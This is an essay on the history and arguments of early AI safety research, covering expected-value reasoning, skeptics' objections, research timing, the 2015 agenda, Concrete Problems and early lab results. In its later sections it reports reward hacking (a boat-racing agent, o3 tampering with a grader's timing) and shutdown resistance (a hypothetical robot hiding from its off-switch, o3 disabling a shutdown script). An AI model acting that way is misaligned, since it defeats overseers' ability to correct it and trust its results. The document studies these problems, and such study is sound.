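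Russell, Dewey and Tegmark answered doubters by comparing safety research to home insurance. Homeowners buy insurance even though they don't expect their houses to burn down, and a modest investment in safety research is likewise justified by a non-negligible chance that AI research will succeed. That seems right about probability, but the comparison makes safety research look more dependable than it is. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and a policy pays out after a fire. Safety research has to prevent harm from systems that nobody has designed yet, and its reliability is unknown.

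### How large must the loss be?

A simple inequality makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Research is worth funding if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Here *C* is the cost of the research, *p* is the chance that general AI arrives in the period considered, *r* is how much the research reduces the chance of disaster if general AI arrives, and *L* is the loss in a disaster.

If the research costs $10 million, there is a 5% chance of general AI, and the research cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, then *p* × *r* is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The research breaks even if the loss is $10 million divided by 0.0005, which is $20 billion. American regulators in 2015 valued the prevention of one death at a little under $10 million. At that value, a $20 billion loss equals slightly more than 2,000 deaths, or about three weeks of deaths on American roads, which is far less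 than the disaster Russell had in mind.

These numbers are invented, and *r* is the least reliable. Cutting the chance of disaster by a whole percentage point is a lot to expect from $10 million of research. If the research cut it by one in a million instead, the break-even loss would be $200 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produced in 2015. Human extinction would still be a greater loss, but the case for the research would rest on a guess about *r* that nobody could check.

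The inequality also compares funding the research only with doing nothing, but the same money might do more good if spent on another problem, or on this one in twenty years.

### Doubts about the probability and the danger

Oren Etzioni had signed the open letter, but in September 2016 he published a poll as evidence that experts didn't regard superintelligence as a threat. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March AAAI had sent 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, a single question asking when "we" would achieve superintelligence. It used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

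Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected to Etzioni's reading of the results in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that the poll hadn't asked about threats, and that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They added that Etzioni's logic would excuse people from worrying about climate change. In a short response, Etzioni said that his poll offered unique data and that time would tell.

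The poll was also a bad way to measure *p*. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years, eight times the 5% in the illustration above, would reasonably have ticked "more than 25 years". Only the quarter who answered "never" clearly rejected the premise.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, rejected it too. He argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that people see a machine do one thing well and credit it with the wider abilities of a person who could do that thing. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he ridiculed a forecast that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would apparently fall from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they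 predict the future* (2017) quotes him as saying that no robots were then working in those jobs and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing them. In the same passage, he listed an AI with different values from ours that might try to destroy us among the "things that are not going to happen".

Brooks's count is good evidence against a forecast about gardeners in the next decade or two, but much weaker evidence about general AI over fifty years. On that longer question, he gave a flat denial, as Rutherford had. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied how to control advanced AI, had made a similar complaint about one of his earlier articles. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the current state of AI, but found that he hardly engaged with Bostrom's and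 Russell's arguments.

Etzioni had a different objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a round-up of skeptical researchers by the writer and former Microsoft engineer Ramez Naam, quotes him as saying that the dystopian vision of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". A machine could be brilliant at answering questions and have no goals of its own. If so, general AI would be less dangerous, and *r* would be smaller, because research can't remove more risk than there is. But the field was not trying to build such machines. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that for about twenty years it had concentrated on agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them.

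The blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post listing distinguished researchers who did take the risk seriously. He doubted that his list and Naam's represented a real controversy, since both camps seemed content for a few capable people to start on the problem and neither wanted to stop AI research. That was largely true in 2015, and it explains how Etzioni could sign the letter.

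Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions left out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to criticizing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns for ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. Lost benefits would belong in *C* if someone proposed to ban or delay AI, but not for a research grant, which gives up none of them.

### Could anyone do useful work yet?

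Andrew Ng had been on the 2009 panel and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. That year he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People hadn't set foot on the planet, so he saw no productive way to worry about crowding there. His remark is partly about *p*, but the more interesting part is about *r*. If nobody knows what general AI will be like, research on making it safe may achieve nothing, however likely or dangerous general AI is.

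Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. He was right that companies were spending heavily to make machines more capable. But knowing that advanced AI will need safeguards doesn't mean anyone can build them before the systems are designed. A stronger answer to Ng would be a list of problems that people could make progress on with the methods they had, and by 2017 several groups had published one.

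The charity evaluator GiveWell, from which the Open Philanthropy Project grew, was more sympathetic to early work but still worried about *r*. Its staff judged in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. Other people might do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand, and make the early efforts redundant. Then *r* would be close to zero even if the early research was good, because *r* counts only what the early money changes.

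GiveWell thought the work was worth supporting anyway, because powerful systems might arrive sooner than expected and a mature research community could take many years to build. Some of the research would also help with nearer problems, including surveillance and autonomous weapons. Russell similarly noted in his slides that even machines less intelligent than people, such as household robots, need to act on human values if they work around people. If so, part of the research would be useful even if general AI never comes.

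GiveWell also noted that applicants had asked the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million in grants. This shows that many researchers were willing to work on the subject, but grant applicants have an obvious incentive to say their projects are feasible. A better reason for optimism was that so little had been tried. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and very few of the people working on these problems were machine learning experts.

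Apart from the money spent on the grant, GiveWell considered the risk that public concern about AI might lead to regulation before anyone understood what to regulate. Its staff thought regulation would be premature in 2015. They guessed that more careful study would make bad rules less likely, and that technical research in particular was unlikely to lead to new rules.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

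If the loss *L* can be as large as anyone likes, the inequality will justify almost any expense, even when *p* and *r* are very small. The problem resembles Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Etzioni made this comparison in a later article. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, responded that he would presumably drop the comparison if the chance of general AI were more than tiny.

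That is a fair response about *p*. A 5% chance is well within the range that people insure against, and in the illustration the loss only had to be $20 billion. But the same worry applies to *r*. A supporter who thinks a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is relying on a number too small for anyone to estimate. Even its sign is uncertain, because safety research might also draw people and money into building more powerful AI.

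The philosopher David Thorstad found a problem with very large values of *L*. According to Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, people who think humanity is in great danger usually weaken the case for reducing that danger. The simplest version of the reasoning supposes that humanity has the same chance *h* of dying out in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. If it gets through this century, the expected value is

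$$v + v(1-h) + v(1-h)^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{h}$$

If the chance of human extinction in each century is a constant *h*, extinction now would lose about 1/*h* centuries' worth of value. That is a thousand centuries if *h* is one in a thousand, but only six if *h* is one in six, because something else would probably have killed everyone soon anyway. Pessimists can avoid this result by supposing that the danger is high now and will fall sharply later, the "time of perils" in Thorstad's title, but then they have to defend that claim too. Six centuries of human life are still worth vastly more than $20 billion, so Thorstad's argument threatens the view that reducing such risks matters more than everything else, but not the case for spending a modest amount to reduce them.

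### Waiting for an alarm

Many people who accepted all this still thought researchers could wait until general AI was visibly closer. Brooks seems to have held a version of this view. In EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that truly intelligent machines would take much longer than people expected and that humanity would have time to adapt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued against waiting in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but only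 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look foolish, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that nothing short of general AI itself would work as an alarm for general AI, because people would always be able to dispute the signs, as they can with smoke. For example, people had once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to win at chess, but when Deep Blue won, they mostly concluded that chess was easier than it had looked.

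Yudkowsky also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thought everyone else was in a worse position to predict, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts know only what is typical in their field. Experts also tend to judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with their present tools, which can improve quickly. He estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week more or less anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

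Yudkowsky chose the historical cases because the forecasts failed, so they have the same weakness as Rutherford's. He conceded that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but argued that they would feel equally sure if they were wrong. Fermi is also a slightly awkward example, because he gave a chain reaction a low probability rather than ruling it out. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said that this meant about ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied with the insurance argument, saying that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

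Yudkowsky's own evidence came from a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One suggestion was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences like the one about the Styrofoam table, in which only common sense can tell a reader what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60%, and within months one had reached about 70%. The prediction held for the two years, but by the end of 2019 the best score was about 90%. The exchange suggests that the panel's confidence about the long term wasn't based on a detailed model of progress, though anyone would find it hard to answer such a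 question in public without preparation.

Readers of the essay had several good replies. One, who expected general AI later than Yudkowsky did, said he should have treated secret progress more probabilistically, since seeing no sign of a breakthrough is still weak evidence that there hasn't been one. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so researchers could choose a milestone in advance, even a fairly arbitrary one, and commit themselves to acting when AI reached it. Etzioni later proposed something similar and called his milestones canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. This works only if the milestone leaves enough time for the research. One reached five years before general AI arrives would be too late if the research takes fifteen.

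Nine years later, Yudkowsky seems to have been right that experts wouldn't agree general AI was near, but wrong that they would be embarrassed to say so. He had expected it to become acceptable to call general AI ten years away only shortly before it arrived, if at all. By 2025, according to *Broad Timelines* (2026) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the head of a leading AI company was publicly predicting it within two years. *Broad Timelines* also mentions a *Nature* article from February 2026 which argued that existing systems already counted as general AI. Ord would set the bar higher, but thinks the question is now debatable. Since experts can't agree on whether general AI has arrived, they were unlikely to agree beforehand that it was ten years away.

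In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says it is a common mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. He doesn't expect the uncertainty about AI's largest effects to clear up until they are happening, when it would be too late for all but the crudest responses. He compares officials who wait to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year, who carries on as normal because experts also think it may not erupt.

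### Early work or later work?

Even someone who rejects waiting for an alarm has to decide which work to do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered that question for all threats to humanity's survival. He began with a reason for delay that he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so a person who spends ten years on AI safety now may find that they worked on the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway.

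Some kinds of work are worth more if they come early. Changing direction, acquiring skills and gaining influence all help more the sooner they happen. An hour spent recruiting people early might also produce a hundred hours of their work later. And some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

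A survey of experts gave median years of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so Ord assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended building up the field before doing most of the technical research. His main exception was early research that showed whether the risk was credible or made the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. The grants of 2015 had much the same purpose.

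Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought that Ord's advice gave too little weight to the chance that AI would come early. Many people will have time to prepare for general AI in 2070, but only people working now can prepare for it in 2030. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared an extra unit of work on AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with one on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"):

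$$\frac{\text{value}_{\text{soon}}}{\text{value}_{\text{later}}} = \frac{P_{\text{soon}}}{P_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{soon}}}{N_{\text{later}}} \times \frac{W_{\text{later}}}{W_{\text{soon}}}$$

*P* is the probability of each case. *N* measures how relevant present work would turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness. *W* is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution. It is included because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success, so an extra year of work matters much more when the total is ten years than when it is a thousand.

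He asked colleagues for estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. The product of these numbers is 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely. A second model assumed that work done now attracts proportionally more work later. That model compares the amounts of work already done, and the median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

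Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was orders of magnitude better than the other, that work on the later case was useful mainly for attracting more attention and effort, and that the models weakly favoured doing more on the early case. He also wanted better estimates, because switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could reverse the answer. There were at most eight estimates of each quantity, all from one institute, and they varied so widely that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest figures and 153 with the highest. A conclusion that depends less on these estimates is that a researcher whose median estimate for the arrival of general AI is 2060 can have good reason to work now on the possibility of 2030. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* develops a fuller model in which a single funder decides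 how much to spend each year on research and on gaining influence.

Cotton-Barratt also explained why few people would volunteer to prepare for general AI arriving early. If it has a 1% chance of arriving within twenty years, it probably won't, and afterwards it will seem as though the chance had always been zero. He wrote that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very probably look like a waste of time.

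## What did researchers first choose to study in advance?

Researchers could make early work less speculative by choosing problems that already existed in a milder form. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark based much of the Future of Life Institute's research priorities document on that idea. Its broad short-term section includes questions about which jobs machines will take over first and whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. They grouped the short-term computer science research under verification, validity, security and control, then used the same four headings for long-term research on general AI.

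### The 2015 agenda

Verification means proving that a system has some stated property. Programmers had already done this for some ordinary software. For example, they had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matched a precise description of what it should do. A driverless car is harder to verify because its designers can't describe in advance every road it will drive on. Russell and his co-authors suggested proving the weaker claim that the car acts correctly given what it knows. If the car also learns, the proof has to cover whatever it might learn, and under the existing theory, useful guarantees required impractically large amounts of data.

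The long-term version of the problem concerned a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Suppose it installs a new version only after proving that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to prove that any action its successor proves safe really is safe. This requires proving that their shared rules of proof are consistent, because inconsistent rules can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So a system can't straightforwardly prove the safety of a successor that reasons by the same rules. Russell and his co-authors didn't know whether anyone could get around this.

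Even a correct proof may be about the wrong property, which is the problem of validity. A typical proof shows that if a system's surroundings meet some assumptions *φ*, then the system's behaviour meets some requirements *ψ*. In practice, *φ* may be false, or *ψ* may not be what people want. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives an example of a badly chosen *ψ*, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible but can also empty its container. If each gram of dirt earns a point, cleaning up 10 grams earns 10 points. The designers should have rewarded a clean floor instead, because the robot can earn another 10 points each time it dumps the dirt and collects it again.

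In the long term, designers might want a system to act on its own in many areas of life, and nobody could write down all the preferences it would need to respect. Russell and his co-authors therefore wanted research on systems that learn people's values, for example by inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers what someone finds rewarding from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward.

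A household robot that sees its owner vacuum around a half-finished jigsaw puzzle can't be sure whether the owner wants to keep the puzzle or missed it by chance. Suppose people who care about a puzzle steer around it 90% of the time, and people who don't care do so 10% of the time. After one detour, a robot that started out undecided should be 90% confident that the owner cares, and after two, almost 99%. But the inference depends on how accurately the robot models people's behavior. If it assumes that people always do what is best for them, it will conclude that a procrastinator wants to finish late.

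A very capable system might also manipulate the reward signal itself. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt still has to collect it again, but if it could alter its own dirt sensor, it could get the maximum score without moving. Russell and his co-authors thought very capable reinforcement learners were likely to do something like this.

In security, the short-term problems were keeping hackers out of AI systems and using AI to detect intrusions. In the long term, an AI system might itself be the attacker. If the problems of validity and control were still unsolved by then, people might have to run the system inside a "container", a computing environment that limits what it can affect.

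The short-term problem of control was how to keep a person meaningfully in charge, for example when an automated car returns control to its driver. The long-term problem was that a machine might resist being switched off, as Russell had warned in Puerto Rico. Researchers call a system corrigible if it doesn't resist correction. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner wants to turn it off at noon to fix its faulty reward. It would earn 50 more points by staying on, so if it can plan ahead, it does better by hiding under the sofa. The designer could give it 50 points for being switched off, so it scores the same either way. But then it gains nothing by keeping the switch working, and if the designer gives it 60 points by mistake, it scores higher by getting itself switched off.

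In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, in work on what they called the off-switch game, proposed making the robot unsure about what its owner wants. Let *U* be the value of the robot's plan to the owner, which may be negative. If the robot leaves the decision to an owner who knows *U*, the plan goes ahead only when *U* is positive, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

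The left side is the average value of letting the owner decide, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice on its own. If the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average, but letting the owner decide is worth 6. So the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of *U*, even wrongly, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes.

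### What the first grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million in 2015 and kept another $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the Open Philanthropy Project provided $1,186,000 of the $7 million after its staff found more good proposals than Musk's contribution to that round could cover.

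The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes projects on nearly every part of the agenda. Dietterich planned to build learning systems that detect situations their designers hadn't anticipated and respond by acting cautiously or asking for help. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences without assuming that they plan well or resist their impulses. Ramana Kumar planned to build a simple model of a self-modifying system to study the difficulty Gödel's theorem creates. Other grants paid for studies of jobs, legal liability and autonomous weapons. Bostrom received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a research centre on AI strategy.

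Benja Fallenstein of MIRI defended theoretical work by citing Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived the equation for a rocket's motion and described a multistage rocket long before anyone could build one. Fallenstein's team likewise planned to study simple mathematical models of corrigible agents. Tsiolkovsky's equation follows from laws of physics that apply to every rocket, but nobody knew whether future AI systems would resemble the agents in MIRI's models.

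Open Philanthropy's staff thought it was too early to tell which research would matter, so they welcomed the variety, but they noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, perhaps because the institute had advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application hardly worth the effort. The gap mattered more than it seemed to then, because the most capable AI systems of the next decade were all deep networks.

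### "Concrete Problems" and the cleaning robot

Dario Amodei, a deep learning researcher, had helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications. In June 2016 he and five others from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda that started from the systems their field was building. The paper covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

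| Problem | What the robot might do | Why it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route | The objective leaves out other things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers | Asking people about every object would take too long |
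| Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket | It has to experiment in order to learn |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office | Its surroundings differ from those it learned in |

Rewarding a robot vacuum cleaner for a clean floor works only if the robot can measure cleanliness. If it gets points for seeing no dirt, it can earn them by closing its eyes. Amodei and colleagues thought such loopholes had general causes, so designers couldn't avoid them just by taking more care each time.

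They treated side effects in the same general way. Nobody can list every vase, so they considered a penalty for changing the surroundings at all:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, d(s, s_0)$$

Here *R*<sub>task</sub> is the reward for the job, *d* measures how much the present situation *s* differs from the starting situation *s*₀, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. But a robot with this reward would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It would be better to compare *s* with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That also fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing would mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues therefore also considered comparing *s* with the result of a safe but inefficient way of doing the job.

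The paper's practical tone helped to make the subject respectable. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and the five problems as minor at present but important for future systems. MIT Technology Review saw the paper as an attempt to find a middle way between people who worried about superintelligence and those who thought such worries were harming the field. Even Etzioni had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions", according to Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of an interview with Amodei by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

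Amodei thought skeptics had mainly objected to the vagueness of the long-term worries, and that his team had turned them into problems researchers could write papers about. He could also point to failures that had already happened, such as a speech recogniser trained on clear American voices that did terribly with accents or background noise, and Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He told Baum that the same kinds of problem in a system more powerful than people would lead to the scenarios Bostrom described. He disagreed with Bostrom about tactics, because he wanted problems on which researchers could run an experiment, see what failed and try again.

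People already worried about advanced AI liked the paper too. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, the institute's co-founder Krakovna (2016) called it a milestone. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, recommended it as evidence that researchers could make progress. In a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the paper's six authors were friends and advisers of his organisation, so his praise was hardly independent. But five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treated it as the field's landmark paper.

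In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk of human extinction explicitly and at length. They thought one reason was that the same research usually applied to smaller problems, which made more concrete examples. They worried that a method might work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones, and give people false confidence in the meantime.

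### The first laboratory teams

By the time of the interview, Amodei had moved to OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman, Sutskever and others had launched in December 2015 as a non-profit to develop general AI for everyone's benefit. Amodei told Baum that he was following up the agenda with experiments there, and that newcomers and established researchers were asking to join in. In December 2016 he and his colleague Jack Clark described a real case of reward hacking. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

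DeepMind was building a safety team around the same time. In 2016 its researcher Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied what a robot learns when people interrupt it. In their example, a robot gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and bring it inside. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong proved that the learning rule behind DeepMind's Atari player can avoid this mistake, because it values a move by the best move that could follow, regardless of what actually happened next. Their result covers only what a robot learns from past interruptions, so a system that can foresee an interruption might still try to prevent it.

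In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and seven DeepMind colleagues turned several of these problems into small test games. In one, the program has to move a box out of its way and may push it into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. The program gets a reward for reaching the goal, but a score hidden from it also includes a penalty for trapping the box. Two standard learning methods earned the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in the games about faulty objectives. The team noted that this was to be expected, because neither method had a way to handle such problems. Researchers therefore learned little about existing methods, but they could use the games to compare new ones.

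The two teams also worked together. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a program to play Atari games from only a few direct reward signals. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others from OpenAI and DeepMind did something similar. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better, then trained one network to predict these judgements and another to maximise the predicted approval. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, without anyone writing a formula for a good one. It needed about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

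### Two views of how far ahead to plan

Some people who welcomed this research did not think it was necessary to plan for general AI. In 2014, Horvitz helped set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford as a long-running successor to his 2009 panel, and loss of control was one of its proposed subjects. Its organisers gave the first panel the narrower task of considering how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel's 17 members included Brooks and Etzioni.

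The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Its panel thought that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future, and that a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. It recommended more research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and warned that fear could slow AI development or push it into secrecy, which would also hold back work on safety.

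The panel was right that there was no immediate danger in 2016, but it also expected AI to remain specialised, with each application needing years of separate research. That expectation was out of date well before 2030, because by 2023 people were using the same language model to translate, write programs and answer medical questions. The panel also thought superhuman machines were probably impossible, but this didn't follow from its study of AI in a city over the next fifteen years.

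In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had met. It began with a workshop for the grant recipients, and the Future of Humanity Institute reports that Evans presented his work on learning from people who are ignorant or inconsistent. The participants also agreed on 23 principles. The open letter of 2015 hadn't mentioned superintelligence, but the last five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover longer-term issues. They warn against strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, call for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and state that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources".

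The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says that the organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The organisers had chosen the participants, so this doesn't show what the whole profession thought. Support could also be half-hearted. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI's capabilities, but he disliked the hint that superhuman AI might come very soon, and was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. The principles didn't set a date or say how much care and money advanced AI would require, so someone with Weld's priorities could sign them without changing any plans.

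### Which early choices proved useful

Learning from human judgements had the largest practical effect. In 2022 OpenAI used a version of the backflip method to train its language models to follow instructions, and it used the same approach to train ChatGPT. People compare the system's outputs in this method, whereas in the inverse reinforcement learning of the 2015 agenda the system observes people's behaviour. The method depends on people being able to tell which output is better, so it made scalable oversight a practical problem for every company that used it.

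Reward hacking, which the early researchers had identified as a problem, also turned out to be real. In June 2025 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write a fast program, had looked up the answer that the grading software had already computed and had interfered with the timing. This is close to the robot that closes its eyes. In 2016 Amodei thought machines behaved this way partly because they lacked common sense. But when METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no, so knowing what people want was not enough to solve the problem.

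The record on corrigibility is similar. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The reason is less clear. The model may have been protecting itself, or it may have learned in training to finish its tasks whatever got in the way. In either case, the problem remains, but the proposed solutions don't fit language models. They assumed a system with an explicit reward that designers could adjust, and designers can't edit a language model's goals that way.

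Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of general AI also suggests which early research topics lasted. It relies on better oversight and more robust training to produce a well-behaved model, and on monitoring and restricted access in case that fails. These measures correspond to the earlier topics of scalable oversight, distributional shift and containment. Penalties for side effects have mattered less, partly because language models learn from text that people don't want their belongings damaged.

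Verification has fared worst of the four headings. Engineers can prove things about the ordinary software around a large network, but nobody has proved anything about a leading language model comparable to what programmers proved about seL4. The research on self-modifying systems assumed a machine that would accept a new version of itself only with a formal proof that it was safe, and no laboratory has built general-purpose AI that way. AI systems now help develop their successors by writing code and running experiments, and engineers test the results. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent that kind of development, but tests can't give the guarantee that a proof would.

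## Which results after 2015 made general AI look close?

Some early safety research was worth doing even if general AI was unlikely, but researchers needed stronger evidence to plan on its arrival. They got that evidence over the next ten years, first from a board game and later from programs that had learned to predict text.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four of them. Go is hard to play by search because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn. Looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion possibilities, compared with about a million in chess. Good players rely on a feel for promising positions that they can't fully explain, so programmers couldn't write it down as heuristics. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had extrapolated from the recent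 progress of Go programs that one might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years after the book came out, and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

DeepMind's team had AlphaGo learn the judgement that nobody could write down. They trained one network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from strong players' games, then improved it by playing it against earlier versions of itself. They trained a second network to estimate, from a position alone, who would win. AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it concentrated on those the first network rated highly and used the second to help judge the resulting positions.

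AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beat a leading program in each. Its designers built in almost none of the specialist knowledge that Lighthill had criticised earlier programs for needing. But unlike most jobs, all three games have exact rules and a clear result, and the program could play millions of practice games at no risk. AlphaGo was therefore better evidence of how fast AI was progressing than of how to build general AI.

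### The scaling law

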